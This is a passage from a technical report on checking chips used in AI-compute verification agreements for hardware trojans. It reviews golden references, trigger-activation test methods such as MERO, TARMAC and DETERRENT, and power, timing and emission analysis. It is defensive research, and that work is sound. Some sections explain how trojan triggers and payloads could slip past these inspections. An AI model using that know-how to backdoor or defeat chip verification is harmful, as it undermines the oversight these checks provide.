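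The Verifier and the Prover, not the vendor, should write the properties. The Verifier would concentrate on the counts and signatures, and the Prover on what the chip can send out. They could publish the list without revealing the vendor's design, so outside experts could look for missing properties before manufacturing begins.

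## Finding a trustworthy reference to compare the chip with

Once the factory has made a chip, an examiner can no longer read its source code and has to test, measure or photograph it instead. The results are of little use without a reference. If a chip draws 12 milliwatts, the examiner needs to know how much a clean chip would draw. The examiner also has to compare test outputs with expected outputs, and a microscope image with a drawing of what should be there. Even the researchers who found undocumented commands in the ProASIC3 and the ESP32 had to compare what the chip accepted with what the vendor had disclosed.

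Most checks on finished chips compare them with a reference, so they are only as reliable as that reference. The obvious choice is a golden chip, one known to be free of trojans. But an examiner who had a way to establish that a chip was clean could use it on the suspect chip directly and would hardly need the comparison. Davoodi (2018), in *Golden-Free Trojan Detection*, warns that a golden chip may be impossible to identify or may not exist.

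Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, found that existing detection methods need at least a golden chip, access to the design, or design changes made in advance to help with checking. Buyers of off-the-shelf processors usually have none of these. Parties to an agreement can demand the design files and have the chip built for inspection, but they still have to decide which reference to trust.

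### Chips that somebody has taken apart

The most reliable way to show that a chip is clean is to take it apart, which destroys it. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed doing this to only a few chips from a batch. The examiner first records each sample's power use, temperature or radio emissions, then takes the samples apart to confirm they are clean. The measurements then serve as a fingerprint, and the examiner tests the remaining chips against it statistically.

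The examiner needs several samples, because no two chips are identical. *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, 2010) splits each power measurement into the power that every clean chip uses for the same inputs, measurement noise, process variation and any power added by a trojan. Repeating the measurement removes the noise but not the process variation, so the power a small trojan adds can be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between clean chips. Timing measurements can be more sensitive, since a trojan that is tiny compared with the chip may noticeably slow one signal path. But a modern chip has millions of paths, and measuring them all isn't practical.

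Cost is another obstacle. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes the dismantling as expensive. According to *LASCA* (2020), making a small run of golden chips usually costs too much even when a trusted foundry is available.

The examiner also has to trust that the samples represent the rest. If the foundry altered only some chips, clean samples don't show that the others are clean, and an altered chip goes undetected unless its measurements fall outside the fingerprint. More basically, somebody has to decide whether the dismantled chip is clean, usually by comparing it with the layout. In that case the fingerprint is no more trustworthy than the layout.

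### The layout and the simulation

A designer who wants to check a foundry can compare the delivered chips with the layout files the foundry received. An abstract posted by IACR (2022), a cryptographers' association, calls this a straightforward solution, though it takes advanced laboratory equipment and experts.

The examiner must compare the chip with the same layout file that the reviewers approved. Dorschel and colleagues note that an insider or an interceptor could alter the layout on its way to the foundry. If the examiner then asked the foundry for a copy, they would get the altered version, and the chip would match it. The examiner should instead get the file and its hash from the reviewers. The comparison won't reveal a trojan that the reviewers missed, because it will be in both the approved layout and the chip. Even with a perfect layout, the examiner will miss changes that the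 images can't show, such as altered transistor chemistry or the swapped look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues studied.

An examiner can compare the chip's measurements with a simulation instead of a golden chip. Software predicts from the design how much power the chip should use, how fast its signals should travel or what it should emit. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, object that one such method, which predicts emissions from the RTL, still requires a trusted design and an accurate model. *LASCA* uses a trained model to correct the delays that design software predicts. It also describes an earlier method that combines a trusted simulation with measurements from small test structures, which the foundry makes to monitor its process.

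The foundry also normally supplies the transistor models used in such simulations. A dishonest foundry could overstate the expected delays or power use a little, so that a trojan's added delay or power use fits within the prediction. A dishonest designer wouldn't need to alter the models, because if the backdoor is in the RTL, the simulation already predicts the behaviour of a chip that contains it.

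### Other chips, other parts of the chip, other times

An examiner can compare chips from one batch without needing any files. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a method in which the examiner picks several dies at random and tests them exhaustively. If the results agree within the normal range, those dies count as golden. The method's inventors assumed that the attacker had altered only some of the chips. That fits an attacker who swaps chips in transit, or a foundry that uses a second set of masks for some wafers. But a trojan in the RTL, the layout or the only set of masks is in every chip, so the chips agree with one another and all pass.

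The examiner can also compare repeated parts of a single chip with each other. Many processors have several identical cores, and Ansari's design for an AI chip has 10,000 identical security blocks. Two copies on the same piece of silicon went through the factory together, so they usually differ less than two separate chips do, and a change to one copy should be easier to see. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar mention a proposal to compare cores while the chip is in use, by running the same task on several of them and learning over time which ones to trust.

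Comparing identical blocks within a chip works against a foundry that edits one copy, but an attacker who edits the block's source code changes every copy. The method also can't check a circuit that appears only once. In a small verification chip, that probably includes the signing circuit and the memory that holds the key, where a trojan would do the most harm.

Comparing a chip with itself at another time avoids process variation, since the transistors are the same. *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise* (Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2017) compares a chip's measurements in two time windows. A clean chip that repeats the same work from the same starting point should use about the same power both times, but a trojan whose counter has advanced in between may change the power used. The examiner has to trust that the chip's ordinary circuits returned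 to the same state and that its temperature and supply voltage didn't change. The method misses a trojan that behaves identically in both windows, either because it leaks constantly or because its trigger stays inactive. It also misses a random-number generator with altered transistors.

Some methods called "reference-free" still depend on an idea of what is normal. In their work on always-on trojans, Tahghigh and Salmani analysed a chip's emissions at several time resolutions, expecting a clean chip's emissions to vary more from one resolution to the next. They saw this pattern when they measured an encryption circuit with and without a trojan, so they had a clean circuit to compare with. They set no fixed threshold, and an examiner with an unfamiliar chip wouldn't know how much variation to expect.

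To detect trojans with triggers, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, sort a chip's emissions from many test inputs into groups and treat the largest group as normal. The trojan has to be active for part of the test but not all of it, because a trojan that was always active would leave only one group and the chip would pass. Their rule also clears a chip if less than 20% of its measurements look abnormal. But they say a triggered trojan may show up in only 2–5% of measurements, so the rule would clear a chip with such a trojan.

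### When the vendor supplies both the chip and the reference

Suppose a vendor delivers a verification chip together with its layout, a table of expected power readings and ten "golden" samples. If the same backdoor is in the chip, the layout, the samples and the design used to derive the expected power readings, every comparison will match. The matches will show only that the vendor's materials are consistent with each other. Examiners should therefore treat any reference from the vendor as part of what they are examining.

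If the vendor puts a backdoor in the design files, a reviewer may find it by reading them. If the vendor hands over clean files and builds something else, the silicon won't match them. An examiner who both reads the files and compares the silicon with them forces the vendor to hide the backdoor where one of those checks is weak. A careless design review would miss a constant whose origin the vendor kept secret, and imaging might miss a change in transistor chemistry.

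A state that directs both the designer and the foundry has more options. According to the lecture slides *Hardware Trojans*, a foundry has to reverse-engineer a customer's design carefully before it can add a trojan with a specific purpose. A cooperating designer can tell the foundry which wire to change.

The table assumes that the examiner gets design files from the designer and chips from normal production.

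| Reference | Dishonest foundry, honest designer | Dishonest designer, honest foundry | One state directs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample chips taken apart | Good if the samples are representative | Fails if the designer's layout decides what is clean | Fails for the same reason, and the state may also pick clean samples |
| Reviewed layout | Strong, except for changes that images can't show | Only as good as the review | Needs a good review, and misses changes that images can't show |
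| Simulation of the design | Useful, but the foundry may supply the models | Fails if the simulated design has the backdoor | Fails if the simulated design has the backdoor, and the models may be false too |
| Other chips from the batch | Finds changes to some chips only | Fails, because every chip has the backdoor | Finds changes to some chips only |
| Repeated parts of one chip | Finds a change to one copy | Fails if every copy has the backdoor | Finds a change to one copy only |
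| Same chip at another time | Finds trojans whose activity changes during the test | The same | The same |

The chip's own behaviour at another time is the only reference that doesn't get worse from left to right, because neither the designer nor the foundry supplies it. However, comparing the chip with its own behaviour misses more trojans than using any other reference. The other references work against a distrusted vendor only if somebody else provides or checks them.

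### A public design

The parties could build the chip from a public design. Reviewers chosen by both sides would check the RTL, and outsiders could look for anything they missed. This would give the examiner a reference that no vendor controls. The examiner could also load the RTL into an FPGA bought elsewhere, give it and the chip the same inputs, and compare the outputs. Power and timing would differ too much to compare, but the outputs should be identical if the chip signs by a fixed rule and doesn't generate its own random numbers.

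Publishing a design does not show what is in the manufactured chip, however. Baker and colleagues warn that an open-source root of trust (the component that all the device's other security checks depend on) might be present in the chip only as a decoy. An examiner would find the right circuit in the right place, but a different one would sign the reports. The wires connecting the reviewed circuit to the rest of the chip therefore need checking as carefully as the circuit itself.

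Vendors of AI chips would resist publishing whole designs. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm them less than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. The problem is smaller for a separate verification chip, because the parties can commission an open design from the start.

### One design, two foundries

The Verifier could buy a chip from a foundry it trusts, but the Prover would have to host that chip and would have good reason to suspect it. The chip therefore couldn't serve as a reference for both sides. Instead, each side could choose a different foundry to make the same reviewed design, and they could run the two chips side by side on the same measurements.

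If a trojan made one chip undercount operations, a trojan-free chip beside it would report a higher number. The mismatch would appear as soon as the trojan activated, even if no inspection had ever triggered it, which is the main advantage over checks made before installation. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the Verifier's own equipment, in which devices from different suppliers would expose any backdoor whose activation the suppliers hadn't coordinated. A mismatch between two chips shows that at least one is wrong, but a third chip would be needed to suggest which.

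Comparing chips made from the same design at two foundries has three gaps. A backdoor in the shared design is in both chips, so their outputs match. A chip that leaks a key while giving correct outputs also matches its partner. And the foundries use different manufacturing processes, so the examiner can't use one chip's power draw or timing as a reference for the other. Each foundry also needs its own layout and masks, which doubles that part of the cost and leaves two layouts to review. That may be affordable for a small chip on an older process, but it seems impractical for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, which few factories can make.

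### Rebuilding the circuit from the silicon

Inspectors could also reconstruct the design from a sample chip, without using the vendor's layout. They would remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each, identify the gates and trace the wires to produce a netlist of what the foundry made. Baker and colleagues note that chip companies already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes.

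A rebuilt netlist has no names or comments, so it would be very hard to understand on its own, even for a small chip. It is much more useful when inspectors also have reviewed RTL, because an equivalence checker can then compare the two directly. The comparison doesn't rely on the vendor's netlist, its layout or the design software that produced them, so a trojan added at any of those stages should appear as a difference. Many decoys should too, because the inspectors trace the connections as well as the blocks.

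Errors in the reconstruction would appear as differences too. If the image software misread one gate in 100,000, a chip with a million gates would have ten such errors, and the inspectors would have to check each one against the photographs. They would also need to search for components that a digital netlist leaves out, such as A2's capacitor. The rebuilt circuit describes only the chips that the inspectors destroyed, and it is wrong wherever two different cells look the same.

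Reconstructing the chip's circuit and comparing it with a publicly reviewed design is the strongest of these options against a state that controls both the designer and the foundry, because neither the reconstruction nor the reference design comes from the vendor. If the parties can afford it, a second foundry is worth adding, mainly as a check on the chips that nobody took apart.

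## Testing the chip with inputs meant to wake a hidden circuit

An inspector can take apart only a few sample chips, but can test every chip before it goes into service. The tester applies a pattern of 0s and 1s to the chip's inputs and compares the output with what a correct chip would produce. If the pattern triggers a trojan and the payload changes the output, the mismatch exposes the trojan. Process variation doesn't affect this comparison, because a correct chip produces the same 0s and 1s whether its transistors are slightly fast or slightly slow. A trojan of three gates is therefore as easy to detect as one of three thousand, provided that the test triggers it.

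### Why factory tests miss trojans

Chip factories already run tests like these to find manufacturing defects. They usually model a defect as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Software uses the netlist to find inputs that would give a wrong output if a particular wire were stuck. One input can check many wires, so the set stays small. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) reports that a commercial program needed only 796 inputs for a small educational processor with 23,511 gates.

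If the foundry adds a trojan, the trojan's gates are not in the netlist, so the software creates no test patterns for them. The chip passes because all the intended gates work. Gohil and colleagues simulated 100 copies of the processor, each with a different trojan, and the 796 test patterns activated none of the triggers.

If a dishonest vendor put the trojan in the netlist, the test-generation software would create patterns for the trojan's wires too, and some of those patterns would probably activate the trigger. The chip would still pass, because the software calculates the expected outputs from the same netlist. The examiner therefore needs expected outputs from a source other than the vendor.

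### The odds of firing a trigger by chance

The simplest alternative is to try huge numbers of random inputs. On average, the number of tests needed is one divided by the probability that a single test fires the trigger. At a billion tests a second, a specific 32-bit value takes about 4 seconds to appear, and a specific 64-bit value takes about 585 years.

Triggers that combine internal signals follow the same rule. Suppose a trigger needs eight independent signals, each active 5% of the time. All eight are active together with probability 0.05⁸, or about once in 26 billion tests, which takes 26 seconds at a billion tests per second. With sixteen signals, it takes about 21,000 years. For each extra signal, the attacker adds roughly one gate and the examiner's search becomes 20 times longer.

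A billion tests a second is also optimistic, because loading one pattern into a chip can take many clock cycles. At a million tests a second, activating the eight-signal trigger takes seven hours. Signals in real circuits often depend on each other, so a combination can be far more or less likely than calculated here.

### MERO

The best-known attempt to improve on random testing dates from 2009, when Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO*, proposed concentrating on the signals an attacker would probably use. Their method starts from a clean netlist and has five steps:

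1. Simulate the circuit with 100,000 random inputs and record how often each internal signal is 0 and how often it is 1. If a signal takes one of the two values less than 20% of the time, that is its rare value.
2. Sort the random inputs by how many signals each one drives to their rare values.
3. Take the inputs in that order and flip their bits one at a time, keeping each flip that brings more signals to their rare values.
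4. Keep the modified input if it helps a signal that hasn't yet reached its rare value N times. The researchers mostly used N = 1,000.
5. Stop when every rare signal has reached its rare value at least N times.

The method relies on chance rather than targeting a particular trigger. If each signal takes its rare value many times, several signals will sometimes do so together. As a rough estimate, suppose a trigger has q signals and signal i takes its rare value with probability pᵢ. The first signal needs about N/p₁ random tests to reach its rare value N times. All q signals coincide in a fraction p₁ × p₂ × … × p_q of those tests, so the trigger should fire about N × p₂ × … × p_q times. With N = 1,000, a trigger with four signals at 20% should fire about eight times, while one with eight signals at 5% has less than a one-in-a-million chance of firing at all.

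Chakraborty and colleagues simulated random trojans in eight standard test circuits, the largest with 6,500 signals. For triggers that combined four rare signals, MERO's tests fired 93.5% and exposed 82.8% of the trojans. About 11% of the trojans fired but went undetected because the wrong value never reached an output. Factory test patterns fired 19.7% of the triggers and exposed 13.4% of the trojans.

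These triggers were fairly easy to fire, however. Four signals at the 20% limit coincide once in 625 random tests, and 100,000 random inputs exposed 72.3% of the trojans. In three of the eight circuits, the random inputs exposed more trojans than MERO did. MERO's main advantage was that it needed fewer inputs, about 14,500 on average.

The 2009 figures are out of date. *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) tested MERO on triggers that combined eight rarer signals. MERO fired 30.7% of them on average across nine circuits, and 0.2% in a small processor. In one circuit, it brought every rare signal to its rare value at least 1,000 times but fired only about half of the triggers. In larger circuits, it almost never activated the rarest signals. According to *AdaTest* (2022), an early successor that combined a genetic algorithm with a logic solver fired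 more triggers than MERO but was slow and used a lot of memory.

### Searching for signals that can be active together

Lyu and Mishra's method, TARMAC, looks for large groups of rare signals that one input can activate at once. It picks a rare signal at random and uses a logic solver to find an input that gives the signal its rare value. Then it adds a second signal and looks for an input that gives both signals their rare values. If there isn't one, it drops the second signal and tries another. When no more signals can be added, the last input the solver found becomes a test. TARMAC repeats this from new random starting points.

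An input that activates 50 rare signals together also fires every trigger made from any eight of them, which is about 537 million triggers. With the same number of tests as MERO (25,042), TARMAC fired 95.6% of the eight-signal triggers in the small processor. TARMAC generated its tests in 5.4 hours, compared with 76 hours for MERO, and in less than seven minutes when it ran on 64 processor cores.

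DETERRENT, the method of Gohil and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning for the same search. The program adds rare signals to a group one at a time and gets a reward that grows with the square of the group's size, so it learns to build large groups. A solver then turns the biggest groups into tests. The table gives the share of triggers fired in each study, though the studies used different triggers and numbers of inputs.

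| Triggers in the test | Random inputs | Factory patterns | MERO | TARMAC | DETERRENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four signals, each below 20%, eight circuits (Chakraborty and colleagues) | 88.7% | 19.7% | 93.5% | – | – |
| Four signals, each below 10%, four small circuits (Gohil and colleagues) | 27.8% | 10% | – | 83.5% | 95.8% |
| Eight signals, each below 10% or 0.5%, nine circuits (Lyu and Mishra) | 13.4% | – | 30.7% | 93.1% | – |

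Gohil and colleagues also claim that DETERRENT needs 169 times fewer tests on average. Two circuits, with reductions of 663 and 514 times, account for nearly all of this. In the other five circuits in the average, the reduction was between 1 and about 5 times. The result for the small processor is more informative. DETERRENT activated 97% of the triggers there with 1,304 tests, while TARMAC activated all of them with 25,000. An inspector testing a few hundred verification chips could easily run the longer set.

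The largest circuit in the DETERRENT study was that processor, with 23,511 gates. Ansari's proposed security blocks have fewer than 40,000 transistors each, or about 10,000 simple gates, so they are within the range these methods have handled, but a complete AI chip is not. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) describes how hard it is to find rare events in designs with millions of nodes. In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, Jayasena and Mishra found that TARMAC slows sharply as the number of rare signals grows. They instead have commercial factory-test software treat each rare signal as a defect and produce many different tests for it. They also cover rare branches in the source code, such as a step that runs only when a key has one particular value.

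All three methods in the table also assume that the tester can set every storage element directly, through test circuitry called a scan chain. On a verification chip, an open scan chain could expose the signing key, so inspectors would have to run these tests before anyone loads the keys, then check that the chain is permanently closed. A trojan's own counter would probably not be on the chain, so testers couldn't set it directly. The trojan could also stay inactive whenever the chip is in test mode, so inspectors should repeat as many tests as they can through the ordinary inputs.

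### COVERT

TARMAC and DETERRENT need the chip's netlist, which buyers of commercial processors don't get. COVERT, a method by Hasan and colleagues, instead uses an open-source processor that runs the same instructions as the target, or similar ones. It simulates ordinary programs running on that processor to find signals that are rarely active, then traces each one back through the processor's source code to the instructions that affect it. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, turns the trace into a description of an event, such as a memory access at a misaligned address, and writes a program to cause it. If the program fails, the model gets the error message or examples of earlier successes and tries again.

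The researchers derived their programs from an open-source processor called mor1kx Cappuccino and tried them on two others. Marocchino runs the same instructions but has a different internal design. PicoRV32 uses a different instruction set, so the language model had to translate the assembly-language programs. The programs caused 253 of the 304 events in the rarest group (a rate of 5% or less) in Marocchino, or 83%, and 86 of 101 in PicoRV32, or 85%. The share of event sequences they caused in Marocchino ranged from about 60% in the circuitry that fetches instructions to nearly all in the arithmetic unit.

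These percentages give the share of rare events that the programs caused, not the share of trojans detected. The researchers didn't report how many planted trojans produced a visible error. The two "commercial" targets were open-source designs running in simulation, where the researchers could observe every internal signal. On a purchased chip, a tester would see only the outputs and couldn't tell which events had occurred. The percentages also leave out signals that never changed during the simulation, which are the ones an attacker would be most likely to choose.

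For PicoRV32, the translated assembly programs added only about 2% to coverage. Hasan and colleagues don't claim completeness, and they expect lower coverage on processors with features that the reference design lacks. COVERT is still useful for a small processor inside a verification chip, because its programs create situations that ordinary software rarely does. It would be hard to apply to an AI accelerator unless somebody had published a similar design.

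### What these tests cannot reach

Most of these methods assume that an attacker builds the trigger from rare signals. A circuit that compares a 128-bit challenge with a secret constant doesn't need rare signals, because each bit of a random challenge is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At a billion tests a second, guessing the constant would take about 10²² years. *TroLL* (2023) studies triggers that avoid rare signals, and tests designed for rare signals do little better than random inputs against them.

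The examiner has a better chance of finding the secret value if the comparison circuit is in the netlist. A solver can then treat the circuit's output like any other rare signal and often work backwards from it to the value. This fails if the foundry added the circuit later, or if the trigger first passes the input through a cryptographic hash, which is designed to be impossible to reverse.

Chakraborty and colleagues explicitly excluded analogue triggers. MERO may switch a wire to its rare value 1,000 times, but the switches need not come close together, and A2's capacitor charges only if they do. An examiner could add a test that switches each rarely used wire back and forth at full speed, starting with the wires near the signing key and the privilege bits. This might set off an A2-type trigger, though none of the methods above includes such a test. Triggers that respond to heat or supply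 voltage need their own tests, and no test can run long enough to set off a trigger with a long enough counter.

Some payloads never cause a wrong output. A trojan can leak the key through power use, or make k predictable while the signatures stay valid. Jayasena and Mishra's assumption that an active trojan produces a mismatch with the expected result fails in both cases. If the chip picks k at random, there is no expected signature to compare with, which is another reason to choose a scheme with only one valid signature per message.

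### What a pass allows an examiner to write

A pass is evidence against triggers that would probably have fired during the tests. If a chip gives correct outputs in n random tests, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a visible error in one such test is below about 3/n. At a million tests a second, a chip goes through 86 billion tests in a day. In that many tests, the trigger with eight signals at 5% would fire about three times on average, with a 3% chance of not firing at all. A trigger that needs one particular 64-bit value would have about a one in 200 million chance of firing.

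An examiner can measure the coverage of tests from a program such as TARMAC by adding thousands of random triggers to copies of the netlist, then counting how many the tests activate and how many of those cause a visible error. The second count belongs in the report because activating a trigger doesn't help the examiner if the effect goes unnoticed.

This coverage shouldn't be converted into a probability that the chip is clean, because the attacker may not have chosen the trigger at random. If the examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a chip contains a trojan, and the tests expose 90% of random trojans, a pass lowers the 10% to about 1% when the trigger was chosen at random. If the vendor also has TARMAC and picked a trigger that its tests miss, a pass leaves the figure at 10%. The examiner can make the vendor's choice harder by generating the tests from a random number drawn after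 delivery, since TARMAC then produces a different set, but this won't help against a trigger that every set misses.

The examiner's report should list how many chips were tested, the kinds and number of inputs, the temperatures and voltages, whether the scan chain was open, and the source of the expected outputs. It can fairly conclude that no output differed from the reviewed design in those tests, and that the tests would have exposed a stated share of randomly chosen triggers of a stated size. "No trojan found" is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the chip has none.

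## Comparing power use, timing and emissions across chips

A trojan that no test input activates is still physically in the chip. Its transistors leak a little current whenever the chip has power, its trigger adds load to the wire it taps and slows the signals there, and its wiring gives off a faint electromagnetic field. Engineers call such physical by-products of computation side channels, and an examiner can measure them without activating the trojan or knowing its purpose.

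Test inputs designed for rare signals are still useful here. Even if a trigger that needs eight signals never fires, some of its gates switch and draw current when two or three of those signals coincide. According to *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, this partial activation is enough for methods that measure current.

An examiner should look for idle trojans at low clock speeds and for counters, which switch constantly, at high ones. Switching power rises with the clock speed, while leakage depends on the number of gates and continues when the clock stops. If a chip with 100,000 gates contains an idle trojan of 100 gates, the trojan adds about 0.1% to the power draw when the clock is stopped. If leakage is a tenth of the chip's power at full speed, the same trojan adds only 0.01% at that speed. Leakage also rises with temperature, so every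 chip has to be at the same temperature during the measurement.

### The 2007 method

This line of research began when Agrawal and colleagues proposed fingerprinting a few sample chips and then dismantling them. According to UNM's slides, the examiner picks a small set of inputs that exercises as much of the chip as possible and averages repeated measurements. The examiner then checks the dismantled samples by comparing scans of each layer with the original masks.

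The researchers tried this only in simulation, on circuits for the encryption algorithms AES and RSA. Their trojans activated at a set clock count or when a particular value appeared. UNM gives the trojans' sizes as 0.01% to 10% of the chip, while Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, give 0.01% to 1.4% for the RSA circuits. The simulated process variation was ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%. Agrawal and colleagues reported that they could detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They added that detecting even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require design changes. Jin and Makris consider the method useful when the trojan is relatively large and the variation low, and warn that it can miss small trojans at ±7.5%.

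### Why total power hides a small trojan

Suppose clean chips draw 100 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 milliwatts because of process variation, and a trojan adds 0.1 milliwatts. If a single reading is typically off by 1 milliwatt, averaging 10,000 readings reduces that error to 0.01 milliwatts, because random noise falls with the square root of the number of readings. The examiner might then find that a chip draws 103.20 milliwatts, but many clean chips draw that much, and the trojan's share is only a fiftieth of a standard deviation. More readings won't help, because they don't reduce the variation between chips.

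Measuring a smaller area makes a trojan easier to detect. A trojan that draws 0.1 milliwatts adds 10% to the power of a region that normally draws 1 milliwatt. If the standard deviation between regions is 5%, that increase is two standard deviations.

Two standard deviations is still a weak signal. An examiner who flags every region that far above average would catch about half of these trojans, but would also flag 2.3% of clean regions. If a chip has 100 regions that vary independently, 90% of clean chips would have at least one flagged region. To reduce this to one clean chip in a hundred, the examiner would have to raise the threshold to about 3.7 standard deviations, which would catch only 4% of the trojans.

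So the examiner also has to reduce the variation. Neighbouring regions of a chip tend to vary together, so dividing one region's power by its neighbours' removes much of the variation. If that left 1% variation, the same trojan would stand out by ten standard deviations. Agrawal and colleagues instead used differences over time. A chip with leaky transistors draws more power throughout the test, while a trojan's counter adds small bumps at particular clock ticks. Their software learned how clean chips usually differ from one another, then looked for differences that didn't fit those patterns.

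UNM's slides describe a test of regional measurement on 45 chips that IBM made in a 65-nanometre process. Jim Aarestad and colleagues measured the currents through four supply contacts simultaneously and plotted them against each other in pairs. A chip counted as suspicious if it fell more than three standard deviations from the usual relationship in any plot. Correcting for differences in each chip's power wiring increased the number of detections.

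The trojans in that study were extra currents of 8 to 62 microamperes that the researchers switched on at nine places in the chip. At the chip's 0.9 volts, the smallest used about 7 microwatts, about 14 times the most power A2's trigger used in simulation. The correction also relied on special circuits in the design, and Dubrova and colleagues point out that a factory can alter detection circuitry so that it never reports the trojan.

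### Timing, electromagnetic emissions and heat

*HOST Hardware Trojans II* (2018), another set of UNM slides, explains that a tiny trojan can show up more clearly in timing than in power because a supply current measurement covers a wide area, while a signal path's delay depends only on the components on that path.

Jin and Makris simulated 990 clean copies of an encryption circuit and 800 copies with a trojan. The circuit was the size of 3,147 simple gates, and they varied the gates' delays by up to 7.5%. Each copy had 10,432 path delays, one for each of 163 test patterns at each of 64 outputs. For each output, software reduced a copy's delays to three numbers, which it treated as a point in space. It then drew a boundary around the clean copies' points for that output. A copy passed only if its points were inside or near the boundaries for all 64 outputs.

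They report detecting every trojan that changed a signal inside the circuit by putting an extra gate in its path, including comparators that took up only 0.13% of the circuit's area. They had less success with a counter that only read a signal, because it added less delay, even though it was larger than the comparators at 0.76% of the area. They concluded that the method needed more work for trojans of that type.

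The simulation was also an easier test than manufactured chips would be. Each simulated copy had its own set of altered gate delays, so identical gates within a copy would have sped up or slowed down together, whereas neighbouring gates in real silicon can differ. Before relying on the 100% figure, an examiner would also want to know the false-alarm rate on clean chips that weren't used to set the boundary.

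Delays on real chips are also hard to measure precisely enough to reveal a small trojan. One on-chip timer in UNM's slides has a resolution of about 25 picoseconds, while A2's trigger added 1.2 picoseconds of delay in simulation. The timer's designers averaged each path's delay over many chips, which cancels random variation but keeps any delay that every chip shares. They then compared the average with a single simulation, so the result depends on the simulation's accuracy.

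An electromagnetic probe picks up activity near its tip without any connection to the chip. For their February 2026 study of triggered trojans, Tahghigh and Salmani measured 64 points on a chip's surface to find the best position. The signal there was 60–80 millivolts with an encryption circuit running, and 32–37 without it. Placing the probe slightly differently on the next chip could change the signal in a way that looks like a trojan. The probe was 1.25 millimetres wide. On a chip as small as the A2 test chip (2.1 square millimetres), it would cover more than half the surface and do little to locate a trojan, so small verification chips need finer probes.

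Temperature is the least sensitive of these measurements because heat spreads through the silicon, which blurs small sources. Forte, Bao and Srivastava proposed using the temperature sensors already in many systems to detect the extra power a trojan draws once it activates, and they tested the idea in simulation. This method would suit monitoring during operation better than searching for idle trojan circuits.

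The times in the table are rough estimates for a small chip, once the test program exists.

| Measurement | Sensitivity | Equipment | Time per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | Poor for small trojans, because of process variation | Stable power supply, oscilloscope or current meter | Seconds |
| Power by region | Better, especially when regions are compared with each other | Separate access to several supply contacts | Seconds to minutes |
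| Path delay | Good for gates in a signal's path, weaker for circuits that only listen | Tester with an adjustable clock, or timers in the chip | Minutes for thousands of paths |
| Electromagnetic probing | Depends on the probe's size and position | Probe, oscilloscope, positioning stage | Minutes for one position, hours for a detailed map |
| Heat | Active trojans that use enough power to warm their surroundings | Sensors in the chip, or an infrared camera | Minutes, because temperatures have to settle |

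### Claims of detection without a golden chip

Most such methods need a golden chip and miss small trojans that stay inactive during testing, according to the description of *Side-channel signal*, a public dataset of measurements. Several studies from 2026 claim to have overcome one of these limitations. The table covers three emissions studies by Tahghigh and Salmani, the third of which is *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026), and one power study, *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026).

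| Study | Device | Trojans | Active while measured? | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahghigh and Salmani, January | AES circuit | One, with an eight-flip-flop circuit that leaks the key | Always | Visible difference, no rate | No rate |
| Tahghigh and Salmani, February | AES circuit on an FPGA | Four, sizes not given | For part of each run | 4 of 4 | None on one clean circuit |
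| Tahghigh and Salmani, March | AES circuit on an FPGA | The same kind of key leaker, and a 101-gate oscillator | Always | Visible difference, no rate | No rate |
| Senevirathne and colleagues, July | AES and serial-port circuits on two FPGA boards | Six, 0.29% to 4.46% of the circuit's area | Active ones, plus noise imitating inactive ones | Accuracy of 92–100% for active, 56–92% for imitated inactive | No separate rate |

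The January and March studies used the same basic method, which counts how many statistical groups are needed to describe the emissions at each time resolution. In January, the clean circuit needed fewer groups as the resolution became coarser, while the circuit with a key-leaking trojan needed few throughout, about three in the middle of the range. In March, the same kind of trojan stayed near the maximum of ten groups, and the oscillator needed fewer at coarser resolutions, as the clean circuit had in January. An examiner who applied the January rule to an unfamiliar chip might therefore have passed the oscillator as clean. The March study added other measures, such as how much the count varies between runs, but both studies relied on knowing which circuit was clean. Tahghigh and Salmani acknowledge that probe placement and noise can affect the results.

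The February detections depended on how often the researchers activated the trojans. One trojan that leaked the key was switched on halfway through 1,000 inputs and stayed on, so about half the measurements looked abnormal. Another, which turned off encryption, was active for only 106 of the 1,000 inputs, but the software classed 21% of the measurements as abnormal, just above the 20% cut-off. If the software had classed the measurements correctly, the share would have been about 11% and the chip would have passed.

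Senevirathne and colleagues still needed clean measurements to train their model and labelled examples, some with trojans, to set its threshold. They simulated inactive trojans by adding random noise to clean measurements. With noise at 1% of peak power, accuracy was 55.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. It rose to 80.2% at 3% and 92.2% at 5%. They acknowledge that trojans below 3% may escape detection and that a real trojan may not resemble random noise. The trojan in the worked example above added 0.1%.

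None of the four studies reports results from custom-made chips that a foundry might have altered. An FPGA is convenient for research because the same physical device can hold the clean circuit and then the altered one. But this removes process variation from the comparison, which is the main difficulty with delivered chips. Adding a trojan can also make the design software rearrange the rest of the circuit, which may account for some of the measured difference. Senevirathne and colleagues' data came from two boards, too few to show how much a production run varies.

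### Screening every delivered chip

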